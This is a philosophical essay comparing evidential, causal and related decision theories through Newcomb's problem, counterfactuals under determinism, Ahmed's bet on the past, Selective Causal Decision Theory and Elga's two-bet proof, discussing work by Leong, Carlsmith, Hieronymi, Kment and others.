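- right: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,900

Evaluated by point counterfactuals, they are worth the same, because the prediction stays fixed whichever lever she imagines pulling.

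To show what is wrong with the second evaluation, Leong supposes that a ten-sided die determines Alpha's errors. Alpha mistakes a right-puller for a left-puller only when the die shows ten. Suppose the agent is a left-puller and the die shows seven. When she imagines pulling right with the prediction unchanged, she imagines a right-puller whom Alpha mistook for a left-puller on a seven, which the rules exclude.

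But if the die shows ten, the rules allow the case she imagines, so even by Leong's standard, her point counterfactual fits the rules of the game one time in ten. And if Alpha had a good record but no rule about when it errs, the description of the game would not exclude any combination of act and prediction, because a record of correct predictions doesn't make a mistake impossible. The only thing wrong with the imagined case would then be that her brain and the laws of nature lead to a different act.

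### A different past without backward causation

If the prediction varies with the act, it can look as though the act changes the past. Leong's reply distinguishes raw reality from augmented reality. Raw reality contains only what actually happens. The student with the exam either studies and passes or goes to the beach and fails, and only one of these happens, although he doesn't know which. Augmented reality also contains the counterfactuals that people construct for comparison, so it includes both courses of events.

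Since people construct the additional cases, Leong sees no reason why those cases must share their past with the actual world. One begins with the different act, works back to an earlier state that would have led to it, and includes whatever prediction Alpha would have made from that state. Although one constructs the case by working backwards, causes still come before effects within it, since the agent's earlier state leads first to the prediction and later to the act. On this view, "if I had chosen differently, the past would have been different" means only that a version of me who would choose differently belongs in a story with a different past.

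This answers critics who accuse one-boxers of believing in backward causation. Leong recommends reading an earlier post after this reply, *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019), which aims to give counterfactuals about logical facts a philosophical foundation. But a causal decision theorist can accept that anyone may construct such a story and still ask why it should guide a choice.

People want the cases they compare to obey the laws and the comparison to be fair. If two cases share a past, the agent faces the same boxes in both, which seems fair, but at least one case breaks the laws. If both cases are lawful, one agent faces a full box and the other an empty one, and it's unclear whether their choices can be judged by their winnings. Leong writes that he once believed he had settled the matter in favour of one-boxing, but he came to think he hadn't, because he never explained why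 consistency with the laws should matter more than comparability.

In a further post, *Decisions*, he gives a partial explanation. When someone has predicted the act, at least some of the differences that a different brain state implies must extend into the past. Once the pasts differ in ways that affect the payoff, the fairness of a shared past is already lost, so he prefers to allow every difference that consistency requires. He admits that this is not conclusive. He then models the decision as the choice of an external agent who stands outside all the constructed universes and picks the one with the highest utility. No predictor has scanned this agent, so her choice does not raise Newcomb's problem again.

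Imagining an external agent makes the proposal easier to picture but adds little support for it. She chooses one-boxing because her only options are a universe with a one-boxer and a full box and a universe with a two-boxer and an empty box. If she could also choose a universe in which a tiny miracle makes a predicted one-boxer take both boxes, she would choose that one because it pays $1,001,000, so Leong needs an independent reason for excluding it.

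### Deciding as learning

The LessWrong writer shminux leaves it out because he thinks there is no such world. In his 2018 post *Decisions are not about changing the world*, he proposes that making a decision is just discovering which possible world is actual. He compares people to passengers in an invisible car who keep guessing the next stretch of road and experience their accurate guesses as choices. With a perfect predictor, there are only two possible worlds, one with a rich one-boxer and one with a poor two-boxer. The agent finds out which one she lives in when she sees herself choose.

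One commenter objected that the simile presupposes real steering wheels, which drivers use to steer cars. People, cats and autonomous vehicles all make decisions in the ordinary sense, and investigators ask what a driverless car decided before it crashed. In reply, shminux said that physics contains no "top-down causation" from intentions to the world. But the commenter's claim doesn't require such causation. If a car turns because of the state of its steering software, the software steers the car, even though the software is made of particles that obey deterministic laws.

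The proposal also leaves undecided which probabilities to use. After listing the possible worlds, shminux weights each one's utility by its probability, but EDT and CDT disagree about those probabilities. In one of his examples, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Cancer strikes 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it. Avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000, and smoking is worth $1,000 to people with the lesion and nothing to anyone else. There are eight worlds, depending on whether the agent has the lesion, whether she smokes and whether she gets cancer.

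shminux's claim that the agent who smokes has the higher expected utility is true if the lesion is equally common among smokers and non-smokers. But if it is even 1% more common among smokers, and the agent weights the worlds by their probability given what she does, abstaining has the higher expected utility. A follower of CDT and a follower of EDT can agree on the list of eight worlds and still disagree about smoking.

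The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a case in which the restricted list is much harder to fault. Someone copies a deterministic AI system and puts the original and the copy in distant rooms with exactly the same inputs. Each can send $1,000,000 to the other or keep $1,000 for itself, and each cares only about its own money. Each ends up with $1,000,000 if both send and $1,000 if both keep.

Under CDT, each system should keep the $1,000, since it can't influence what the other does. Suppose a system is 99% confident that its twin will keep. By CDT's formula, sending is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, and keeping is worth $1,000 more. Carlsmith objects that $10,000 is the wrong amount to expect from sending. Unless a computer malfunctions, any system that sends has a twin that also sends, so it receives $1,000,000. He adds that each room has a whiteboard, that whatever one system writes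 on its board appears on the other's, and that neither could make the boards differ even for a prize of $10 million.

Carlsmith infers that either both systems send or both keep. He thinks this makes sending the obvious choice, and nobody can complain here that a predictor is rewarding irrationality. He doesn't think the argument requires a perfect copy, since the two systems' choices would probably still match if one had a red hat and the other a blue one.

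A reader pointed out that if impossibility excludes mixed outcomes, it excludes more than Carlsmith wants. Suppose the program keeps the money when it receives these inputs. Then it is also impossible for both copies of *this* program to send, because only one outcome is consistent with the program actually copied.

Carlsmith could answer that some program could make both agents send, while no program running properly on identical inputs could make one send and the other keep. That is a real difference between the outcomes. But if he relies on it, he is preferring some departures from the actual facts to others, and he can't justify that preference merely by saying that the departures he rejects are impossible.

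### Contradictory or merely contrary to law

Whether point counterfactuals are "impossible" depends on the kind of impossibility, and logical or metaphysical impossibility would be the most damaging. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, discusses the sentences "If whales were fish, their behaviour would differ from what it actually is" and "If whales were fish, their behaviour would be just as it actually is." Whales are mammals by nature, so presumably they could not have been fish. Orthodox semantics makes every conditional with an impossible "if" part true, so both sentences come out true. If pulling the right lever were impossible in this sense, it would be true both that the agent would have got $1,000,000 by pulling it and that she would have got nothing, so she couldn't use such conditionals to compare the levers.

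But her pulling the right lever is not impossible in this sense, because it conflicts only with her past and the laws taken together. A description can consistently include her actual brain and a pull to the right if it allows the laws to fail for an instant, as in Lewis's local miracle. Such a description gives up the claim that no law would have failed. In *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, Schwarz notes that many philosophers expect trouble for CDT if it has to give up either that claim or the claim that the universe would have begun in the same way.

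The same is true of Carlsmith's twins as physical machines, since one can malfunction and send the money while the other keeps it. The only logical falsehood is the statement that the program itself returns a different output on the same input, so agents that are programs need separate treatment. Leong is therefore right that, given the laws, an agent can't choose differently "with no causal reason", but this doesn't show that a point counterfactual is incoherent.

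A causal decision theorist could concede the inconsistency and call the point counterfactual an idealisation. Engineers get good answers by treating a beam as perfectly rigid, although no beam is. In *Decisions*, Leong accepts that CDT's counterfactuals are often useful, because their inconsistencies usually don't affect the choice, but he thinks they do when someone has predicted that choice.

Whether he is right depends on what the idealisation is for. If it is meant to measure what difference the act makes, it works well in the Prediction Problem, where it correctly shows that pulling one lever rather than the other makes no difference. It fails badly if it is meant to estimate how much money people who pull each lever go home with. Fernandes argues that reasoning about control and reasoning from evidence need different counterfactuals, so on her view a counterfactual designed for reasoning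 about control isn't defective because it gives poor estimates from evidence. Leong has to show that an agent should choose by reasoning from evidence, and no fact about determinism seems to show that.

The agent's ignorance supports the timeless comparison more than the point one. She doesn't yet know which lever she will pull, so both acts are open as far as she knows, even if only one is compatible with the past and the laws. This explains how a deterministic agent can deliberate without any confusion about physics. But if she is certain that Alpha is perfect, she can already rule out the cases where her act differs from Alpha's prediction. A follower of CDT has to say that these cases matter even though she knows they won't happen. That is reasonable, since people often learn from hypothetical cases they know to be false, but her ignorance does not support it.

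### Which other agent?

Timeless counterfactuals avoid breaking the laws, but they leave it unclear which agent to imagine. Leong asks us to imagine an agent with different decision-making faculties without specifying how they differ. Many such agents would pull the right lever. One misreads the instructions, another thinks right is lucky, and a third has no use for money.

In the Prediction Problem, this does not affect how much Alpha pays, which depends only on the predicted act and not on the reasons for it. It does affect how much the money is worth to the agent, since the third agent places no value on $1,000,000. A sensible comparison has to keep the original agent's values and change only something about how she reasons. Schwarz found the same difficulty in the glitch and the change of motives.

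It is even harder to say which past the agent should imagine. In the case of the parasite that causes an attraction to cats, an agent who would actually pet the kitten imagines being someone who would refuse. In one lawful history that leads to a refusal, she never caught the parasite, so refusing looks healthier. In another, she has the parasite but dislikes being scratched. Leong's advice to let everything differ that consistency requires doesn't settle which history to imagine, because both are consistent. If she weights the histories by their probability given that she refuses, she arrives at EDT's advice not to pet the kitten.

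FDT avoids this result by varying only what depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure. That restriction might be right, but consistency alone doesn't require it. Leong acknowledges this in *Decisions*, where he sets aside how to construct the universes and observes that the construction seems easy in Newcomb's problem because the problem's description already includes the instructions. Someone deciding whether to pet an actual kitten has no such description.

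### Predicting one's own act

The claim that both levers are open as far as the agent knows raises the question of what she may believe about her choice while making it. Some philosophers, including Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, have held that while an agent is deciding whether to do something, she can't have a credence that she will do it.

If that were so, both standard theories would need some repair. EDT uses the probability of a state given an act, usually defined as P(S and A) divided by P(A), which is undefined when P(A) is. CDT needs the AI system's credence about what its twin will do, but since the twins always match, this must equal its credence about what it will do itself. With a perfect predictor, the same holds for the credence that the opaque box is full. CDT would still recommend two-boxing, because it comes out $1,000 ahead whatever that credence is, but the expected payoffs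 would have no definite values.

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, rejects the thesis partly because lacking credences about one's own choices would mean lacking credences about other things too. Suppose he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a credence about where he will go, he can't have one about whether she will be worried. He also finds it odd that an onlooker could assign a probability to his choice while he could not, even though he has more evidence about himself.

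Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a limited version. They argue that gaps in credence are ordinary. If Miss Marple was 75% confident of the butler's guilt before lunch and is now considering new evidence, it would be misleading to report that she is still 75% confident. They also give a deeper reason specific to deliberation. When a guesthouse owner asks a guest whether he will have toast today, the guest normally answers by deciding. If she then asks whether he *expects* to order toast today, he can only take this as the same question again. He can answer a question about tomorrow's toast with a prediction because he isn't deciding about tomorrow.

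Their version excludes fairly little. The guest may remember what he thought earlier, and he may learn what he will do from a tentative decision. But while deciding, he can't estimate his own choice from the evidence as he would a stranger's. They add that the thesis is trivially false on broader meanings of "credence", "deliberation" or "agent", so much of the disagreement with Hájek seems to be about what these words mean.

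Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, thinks the important question is how a person should use a prediction when deliberating. She compares two people who each have a 30% chance of running a marathon. One needs to win a place in the race through a lottery, and the other has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the second runner would be wrong to treat her training like a lottery draw, because whether she trains is up to her. She should still use her poor record, for example by finding people to train with.

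Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, goes further and argues that someone can be certain what she will decide and still have to decide it. In her example, a woman pays neuroscientists to use a chip in her brain to make sure she decides to go for a walk at 7:30 each morning. At seven she looks at the rain and decides to stay on the sofa, but remains confident that the scientists will change her mind. At 7:30 she thinks "eh, fine" and goes, so she never had to lose her confidence to decide.

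Hieronymi distinguishes being certain of an outcome from its being out of one's hands. If a genetic condition has a 30% chance of becoming fatal whatever the patient does, the outcome is uncertain but out of her hands. The morning walk depends on a decision even though it is certain. She thinks people who call the future open need only mean that it depends on what they decide. If she is right, a deterministic agent can know what she will choose and still have a choice, and shminux is wrong to equate deciding with learning, since the woman on the sofa had already learned that she would walk but had not yet decided to.

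Certainty about oneself still has limits. Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) allows that beliefs about what one will do can properly enter into one's deliberation, even when they cause trouble. Someone might want above all to do the opposite of whatever he predicts he will do. Then either his prediction fails or he fails to act as he wants. Askell compares this to the halting problem in computer science. No program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and the proof works by constructing a program that does the opposite of what the tester predicts. This shows that no agent can be guaranteed both perfect self-prediction and the ability to defy it, but ordinary people may still be able to predict that they will go for a walk.

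None of this settles whether the point counterfactual is coherent. Hieronymi says a person can settle whether to tell the truth without imagining in any detail the future in which she lies, just as she can settle whether twice two is four without imagining that it isn't. That may well describe many decisions. But EDT and CDT both rank acts by their expected payoffs, so both require a value for the act she won't perform, even if she is certain she won't perform it.

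### Explaining counterfactuals without using them

Leong came to suspect that people can explain counterfactuals only from within counterfactual thinking. In *The Nature of Counterfactuals*, he argues that counterfactuals are tools people construct because they are useful, not part of the world itself, though evolution has shaped how people construct them. Justifying a tool requires considering how things would go with and without it in a range of circumstances, which is itself a counterfactual question. *Decisions* extends the claim to decisions, because choosing one account of decision over another is already a decision.

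He offered $1,000 for the best post engaging with this idea, and a writer called tailcalled won. In *Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”*, tailcalled agrees that people make up counterfactuals but says they don't make up causality. Evolution produces many organisms with slightly different DNA, and what actually happens to them determines which survive. No one has to imagine an alternative, because the variants all exist. Selection of this kind uses no counterfactuals, but it can produce creatures that are good at causal reasoning.

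This explains how people could have come to think counterfactually and why they are often right. It doesn't explain what a counterfactual means, which was Leong's question. His own argument also has a gap, as he acknowledges, because people might need counterfactuals to justify using them but still be able to define them in other terms. He replies that someone could manipulate the symbols without having the concept but would not understand what she was doing. That seems to restate the claim more than defend it.

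Even if the circle is unavoidable, it doesn't favor either kind of counterfactual. An agent in front of the two boxes, after the predictor has left, might ask which kind she should use. If she answers with point counterfactuals, switching to timeless ones would cost her $1,000, because the comparison holds the box's contents fixed. If she answers with timeless ones, switching to point counterfactuals would make her a two-boxer, whose opaque box is almost certainly empty. Leong noticed when he first described the Prediction Problem that, once the prediction is in place, an agent using either standard would conclude that she should keep using it.

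## Betting on the past and the laws: single acts under known determinism

In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT can say that the predictor might have made a mistake this time. In a deterministic world, the distant past and the laws of nature together determine the agent's act, so they cannot fail to match it. The philosopher Arif Ahmed designed a bet whose payoffs depend on this match, which requires an agent who believes in determinism but no predictor.

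### A bet that every taker loses

*Causal Decision Theory is false*, a draft of the 2014 article in which Ahmed published the case, describes a woman called Suzie who is certain that determinism is true. She can accept one bet on P by raising her hand or a different bet on P by lowering it. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day in 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand.

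| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand ($1 on P at 10 to 1) | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Lower hand ($10 on P at 1 to 10) | wins $1 | loses $10 |

P mentions the laws, but it always refers to the actual ones. Whether P is true in an imagined case therefore depends only on how the world was in 10 million BC in that case, and Suzie can't affect that. If she imagines each movement by way of one of Lewis's local miracles, ancient history stays the same, so P does too. CDT therefore gives P the same probability, p, in both rows. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, works out the values:

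- raise: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
- lower: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Raising comes out $9 ahead for every value of p, so CDT recommends it.

But if Suzie raises her hand, the past and the laws determined that she would, so P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1. She knows all this in advance. In the other two cells of the table, she does something other than what the past and the laws determine, so she could win the $10 only if the past or the laws were different.

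As in Newcomb's problem, her two policies are the same as her two acts, so the dispute is only about what else changes when her act changes. In a point counterfactual, her hand goes the other way and P stays the same, whereas in a timeless counterfactual P changes too.

### Whether to take the losing bet

Ahmed concludes that CDT is false. A bookmaker who knew Suzie followed it could take a dollar from her as often as he liked. Ahmed also argues that raising her hand amounts to betting against the laws of nature. In the cases CDT tells her to consider, she raises her hand while P is true only if a miracle occurs. Raising it therefore wins $10 if the laws fail and loses $1 if they hold, and she is certain that they hold.

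He reports that everyone he tried the case on, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred to lower the hand. The causalists among them insisted that CDT must somehow agree. This evidence is informal, but the agreement contrasts sharply with Newcomb's problem, on which people disagree. The case is also less fanciful than a story about an infallible predictor, because many sensible people believe in determinism.

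Ahmed thinks CDT uses the wrong comparison class. Suppose an oracle says that Federer will win 95% of his future matches against Nadal, but that Nadal will win all of those on clay. It would be a mistake to rely on the 95% when betting on a clay match. Ahmed thinks CDT makes the same mistake when it ranks acts by their outcomes across a range of nearby worlds, although Suzie will collect her winnings only in the actual one. In his 2014 book, *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, he says that a decision is less like a fork in a road than a choice between roads that were always separate. On this view, Suzie chooses between a world where P was always true and one where it was always false.

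Some causalists accept the bet. If Suzie raises her hand and loses $1, P was false, and lowering it would have cost her $10. If she lowers it and wins $1, P was true, and raising it would have won her $10. Either way, these causalists say, she would have done $9 better by raising her hand than by lowering it. Their position is at least consistent, since they already reason this way about Newcomb's problem, where Lewis and Sobel both recommended taking two boxes even against a predictor who is certain to be right.

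A familiar argument for two-boxing carries over less well to Suzie's case. Kment presents it as advice to defer to a better-informed version of oneself. Someone who could see into the opaque box would want to take both boxes whatever she saw, so a chooser who can't see should take both too. Someone who knew the laws and the full state of the world in 10 million BC would want Suzie to raise her hand if P were true, but would also know that she was going to lower it. When a predictor is right 99% of the time, seeing into the box leaves both choices possible, but knowing the past and the laws rules out the recommended act.

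A causalist could instead deny that the past is independent of Suzie's act. Some philosophers hold that one thing causes another if the two would still be correlated when an agent freely manipulated the first. On that theory, Suzie's act causally influences the state of the world in 10 million BC, and according to CDT she should lower her hand. Ahmed replies that every human act would then be a cause of every past event that helped to determine it, and he doubts that a theory with this consequence is about causation at all.

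### Selective Causal Decision Theory

Sandgren and Williamson want to keep two-boxing without accepting bets like Suzie's. Their example of the problem is Simone, who is also certain of determinism and has 99% credence in H, a proposition about the past. She is offered a bet that pays a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses her $10 if H is false. Refusing costs her nothing. She knows that H and the laws together determine that she will not bet.

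CDT assigns the bet a value of 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90, and refusing a value of $0. Yet if Simone bets, H is false, so she will lose $10.

CDT's advice to her is not quite stable. As she becomes surer that she will bet, her credence in H should fall. Once that credence drops below about 0.1%, CDT favours refusing, but as she becomes surer that she will refuse, her credence in H should rise again. On James Joyce's version of CDT, deliberation ends with her indifferent between betting and refusing. Sandgren and Williamson think indifference is still wrong, since a bet that she can only lose is worse than no bet.

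They accept that "if I were to bet, I would win a car" may be true. They deny that it gives Simone any reason to bet, because she knows that she could win the car only if the laws were different, and acting in the hope of that is wishful. Their Selective Causal Decision Theory removes such counterfactuals from the calculation in three steps:

1. For each act, set aside every dependency hypothesis under which performing that act would violate the laws.
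2. Spread the agent's credence over the remaining hypotheses in proportion to what she already gave them. If D says that one of the hypotheses set aside for act A is true, the renormalised credence in hypothesis K is C(K | not D).
3. Calculate expected utility as CDT does, but with the renormalised credences, and choose the act with the highest value. An act for which no hypothesis remains is not permitted.

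When Suzie evaluates raising her hand, she sets aside P, because P determines that she lowers it. She then gives all her credence to P being false, so raising is worth −$1. When she evaluates lowering it, she sets aside the possibility that P is false, so lowering is worth $1. In Sandgren and Williamson's version, she gets $2 instead of $1 if she lowers her hand and P is true, which doesn't change the verdict. When Simone evaluates betting, she sets aside H, so betting is worth −$10. Refusing is compatible with H and pays nothing in any case, so she should refuse.

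Under standard CDT, an agent can ignore a hypothesis only by giving it zero credence, which removes it from the evaluation of every act. The selective theory lets her exclude it when evaluating one act and include it when evaluating another, so Simone can think that H is 99% probable but give it no weight when she evaluates betting.

In Newcomb's problem with a 99% predictor, the agent sets no outcomes aside. Even if she believes in determinism, and so believes that some of the four outcomes would violate the laws, she doesn't know which ones. Her renormalised credences are therefore the same as her original ones, and two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead as before. If she instead knew that the predictor's device and the laws guaranteed a correct forecast, she would set aside the full box when evaluating two-boxing and the empty box when evaluating one-boxing, which leaves $1,000 for two boxes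 and $1,000,000 for one.

Sandgren and Williamson distinguish their theory from EDT, which it may resemble, on the grounds that they ask only what the agent believes the laws allow, never what an act is evidence for. They treat the answer as fixed before any calculation begins. The two theories also give different advice in ordinary cases. In the case of the parasite that causes an attraction to cats, no law prevents a healthy person from petting the kitten or a carrier from refusing, so the selective theory, unlike EDT, lets the agent pet it.

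Ahmed also objects that any imperfect predictor can be described as a lottery between a predictor who is certainly right and one who is certainly wrong. Under that description, the selective theory seems to recommend one-boxing in every case. Sandgren and Williamson answer that "the predictor is certainly right" isn't a dependency hypothesis, because it doesn't say what each act would bring about. That answer is correct, but it means the theory's advice depends heavily on how one divides up the possibilities.

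### When the agent is not certain

Suppose Suzie is only 99% confident that P determines that she lowers her hand, and 99% confident that the falsity of P determines that she raises it. Sandgren and Williamson offer three accounts of when she may set an outcome aside, but don't choose between them.

On the strict account, she may set aside an outcome only if she is certain that it violates the laws. She isn't certain, so she sets nothing aside and raises her hand. On the threshold account, high credence is enough, so she lowers her hand if the threshold is below 99%. On the third account, she may set aside an outcome if she *knows* that it violates the laws, and whether she knows this depends on things like how she came by her beliefs and how much is at stake.

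The strict account makes the theory's advice change abruptly. Lowering is $2 better than raising when she is certain, but raising is $9 better than lowering when she is 99.99% confident. Teddy Seidenfeld objected in 1984 to treating certainly correct predictors differently from almost certainly correct ones, arguing that such a tiny change can't affect what someone ought to do. Sandgren and Williamson answer that the change can make something impossible merely unlikely, and that causalists already give weight to unlikely combinations of act and state. This is a reasonable defence of the principle, but hardly anyone is certain of the laws of nature. On the strict account, the selective theory would therefore almost always give real people the same advice as CDT, including advice to take bets very much like Suzie's.

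A threshold avoids this, but any particular threshold looks arbitrary. Sandgren and Williamson suggest that the threshold may be vague, so that for some levels of confidence there is no definite answer about what the agent should do.

Ahmed uses a related case to argue that causalists can't avoid the problem by rejecting determinism. Suppose the laws are chancy, and a proposition Q about the past is false 80% of the time when the agent raises her hand and true 80% of the time when she lowers it. Raising it pays $3 if Q is true and costs $1 otherwise, while lowering it pays $1 if Q is true and costs $3 otherwise. CDT recommends raising, which is $2 better whether or not Q is true. But on average, people who raise their hands lose 20 cents and people who lower them gain 20 cents.

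This version is much less damaging than the original. All four outcomes are now consistent with the laws, and raising the hand sometimes wins $3. The case is like Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 80% of the time, and anyone with an answer to that problem can give the same answer here.

### Whether there is a decision to make

Causalists who hesitate to recommend either of Suzie's bets often say that she isn't facing a decision. Sobel argued that someone in a case like hers can't consistently think that both acts are open to her. Sandgren and Williamson point out that if this were right, nobody who believed in determinism could ever think that more than one act was open.

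Joyce avoids this consequence by making it depend on how the agent divides up the possibilities. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can consider rain and no rain, neither of which settles what she does. If she instead considers "it rains and the laws determine that I take an umbrella", she is only trying to find out what she will do. Most decisions allow the first kind of division, but Suzie's doesn't because her payoffs depend on facts that determine her act.

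Sandgren and Williamson ask why caring about such a fact should take away her choice, when merely believing in determinism does not. They also describe a case in which the response would leave people without advice they seem to need. One of three hypotheses, P, Q and R, is true. P determines the second of two acts, while Q and R each determine the first. The first act costs $100 under Q and pays $200 under R, the second pays $100 under P, and all other payoffs are zero. Barbara is almost certain of Q and Ian is almost certain of R. On the selective theory, the second act is worth $100 to both of them, but the first is worth about −$100 to Barbara and about $200 to Ian. So Barbara should take the second act and Ian the first.

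It seems wrong to tell them both that what they do makes no difference. But Barbara's own beliefs imply that she will almost certainly take the first act, so the advice almost certainly won't change what she does. Joyce could reply that this is what he meant by finding out rather than choosing. That reply fails if Hieronymi is right that someone can be certain what she will decide and still have to decide it.

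### Bets on the laws

CDT also goes wrong when the bet concerns the laws themselves. In a simple version from Gallow, an agent is certain that the laws are deterministic and that miracles never happen. Bet A pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one. Bet B pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one. She should obviously take bet A.

Suppose CDT uses Lewis's counterfactuals. If she takes A, she gets $10, but if she had taken B, there would have been a miracle and she would have got $11. If she takes B, she gets $1, but if she had taken A, there would have been a miracle and she would have got nothing. B pays $1 more than A in both cases, so CDT recommends B.

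*Decision-making under determinism* illustrates how strange this reasoning would sound with the example of a scientist who is confident that a deterministic theory is true, but follows CDT and so signals to her colleagues that it is false. When one of them asks why, she explains that the theory would have been false if she had endorsed it, so she had no choice but to signal a falsehood.

Dorr's recipe, which holds the laws fixed and lets the past vary, gives the right advice about bets A and B. Schwarz notes in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* that it also gives the advice Ahmed prefers in Ahmed's own cases. But Gallow raises the same problem with a bet on the universe's initial conditions. If the agent is certain what those conditions were, and the bets' payoffs depend on them rather than on miracles, Dorr's counterfactuals make the foolish bet come out $1 ahead. Kment similarly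 changes Suzie's bet so that P specifies yesterday's actual state and refers to whatever the laws are. Holding the laws fixed then keeps P fixed, and CDT again recommends the bet she is bound to lose.

If CDT uses Gallow's own counterfactuals, which make both the laws and the past independent of the choice, it gives the sensible verdict on both of his bets.

### Elga's two bets

Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* shows that the difficulty doesn't depend on any particular account of counterfactuals. He considers every theory that, like EDT and most versions of CDT, evaluates an act by supposing that the agent performs it and averaging the values of the outcomes, weighted by her credences on that supposition. Those credences need only obey the rules of probability and give the supposed act a probability of 1.

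Let D say that some particular deterministic theory gives the true laws, and suppose that the agent's credence in D is above 50%. Let H say that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, combined with D, entails that she now raises her hand. She might face either of two choices:

- **The bet on the laws.** She wins one unit of value if she raises her hand and D is true, or if she keeps it down and D is false.
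- **The bet on the past.** She receives a large amount M if H is true, whatever she does, and a small amount T if she keeps her hand down.

A causalist should want her to raise her hand in the bet on the laws, since D is probable and she can't affect it. The bet on the past has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with the state of the world in 1900 in place of the opaque box, so a causalist should want her to keep her hand down. No theory of the kind Elga describes can recommend both. Write P↑ for her credences on the supposition that she raises her hand, and P↓ for her credences on the supposition that she keeps it down. Slightly rearranged, his proof is as follows:

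1. P↑(D) ≤ P↑(H). If she raises her hand and D is true, then the state of the world in 1900 led to this, so H is true.
2. P↑(H) ≤ P↓(H). Otherwise, if M were large enough compared with T, raising her hand would have the higher value in the bet on the past.
3. P↓(H) ≤ P↓(not D). If H is true and she keeps her hand down, D must be false.
4. P↓(not D) < P↑(D). Otherwise she would have no reason to prefer raising her hand in the bet on the laws.

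Taken together, these imply that P↑(D) is less than itself.

Toby Solomon's 2019 paper "Causal decision theory's predetermination problem" develops a closely related difficulty. Causalists tell agents to keep their opinions fixed about everything they can't affect, which here includes both H and D. Building on Solomon, Elga proves that no way of supposing an act can do this. On the supposition that she raises her hand, D implies H, so D can't be more probable than H. On the supposition that she keeps it down, D implies not-H, so D can't be more probable than not-H. If neither supposition changes her opinions, both limits apply to her original credence in D. Since H and not-H can't both be more than 50% probable, D can't be more than 50% probable.

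At least one assumption has to be given up, and Elga doesn't recommend which. One could hold that people do influence which laws obtain, which has some appeal if laws are only summaries of what happens. One could give up two-boxing when the prize depends on the past, as EDT does in general and the selective theory does in special cases. The selective theory isn't meant to handle bets on the laws alone; a companion paper, *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, considers those. Or one could look for a theory outside the family that Elga describes. Gallow's counterfactuals seem to lead to one, because they don't always fit together into a single set of probabilities. One could also suppose acts in different ways in different choices, holding the laws fixed in the first bet and the past fixed in the second, but then one needs a rule for choices that combine the two.

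### Credences that move during deliberation

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) tries to keep both verdicts. Her reply relies on the fact that, under CDT, an act's value can depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to perform it.

In her example, a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. An extremely reliable predictor has left $10 for her in Hoboken if he forecast that she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if he forecast that she would go. Suppose she starts out 75% confident that she will stay. Staying is then worth 0.75 × $10 = $7.50, and going is worth 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. As she leans towards staying, she becomes surer that the money is in Hoboken, which makes staying look even better. On a standard account of deliberation due to Brian Skyrms, she ends up certain that she will stay.

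In a second problem, a different predictor has put $20 in the woman's bank account if the predictor forecast that she would stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus in any case. This is Newcomb's problem. Going is worth $5 more than staying, whatever her credences are. So with the same initial credences, she stays in the first problem and goes in the second. By the time she acts, she is nearly certain of a different forecast in each.

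Fusco applies this to Elga's proof. She agrees that no single set of credences can support raising the hand in one bet and keeping it down in the other. But the agent could begin both bets with the same credences, move towards raising her hand in the first and towards keeping it down in the second, and find each act best when she performs it. If someone insists that the agent faces both bets at once, their payoffs have to be added, and keeping her hand down may no longer be better in every case. CDT is then not already committed to it. In New Jersey, combining the two problems makes staying worth $22.50 and going worth $23.75 at the starting credences, so on Skyrms's account the agent takes the bus.

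The reply works for New Jersey, but it doesn't seem to work for the bet on the laws. If the agent holds the past fixed whichever act she supposes, as Fusco's own rule for facts outside the agent's influence requires, then H is equally probable on both suppositions. Steps 1 and 3 of the proof then imply that P↑(D) is no greater than P↓(not D), so raising her hand is never better than keeping it down. This is true whatever her credences are, even after she has moved towards raising her hand. Fusco says that her approach needn't settle whether the past or the laws would have been different if the agent had acted otherwise, but the verdict on this bet appears to depend on which of them would have been.

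### Using EDT when the past determines the act

Kment gives up the claim that an agent should always prefer an act that does better in every state she can't affect. In his first case, an agent and her neighbour Mary each have a button. The first press of either button will improve the world, and later presses will do nothing. The agent is certain that Mary will press hers tonight. Pressing first would make the agent the cause of the improvement, but if she doesn't care who causes it, she has no reason to press. Kment concludes that agents should hold fixed the facts their decision doesn't affect and ask which act is best given those facts, rather than aim to cause good outcomes as such.

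For Suzie, the unaffected facts include the connection between her act and P, because the laws and the past ensure it. With this connection held fixed, she loses $1 if she raises her hand and wins $1 if she lowers it. More generally, on Kment's theory, an agent should use EDT assuming that unaffected facts determine her act, use CDT assuming that they don't, and average the results, weighting each by how probable she thinks its assumption is. A slight doubt about determinism then changes the value of an act only slightly, so his theory avoids the abrupt change that occurs in the strict version of Sandgren and Williamson's theory.

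Kment's theory also departs much further from CDT. It implies that an agent who is certain that facts outside her influence determine everything she does should use EDT for every choice. It seems she should then take one box in Newcomb's problem even if the predictor is imperfect, and perhaps refuse to pet the kitten. Kment accepts that his view disagrees with CDT about some versions of Newcomb's problem. A causalist who only wanted Suzie to avoid a foolish bet may think this is too much to give up.

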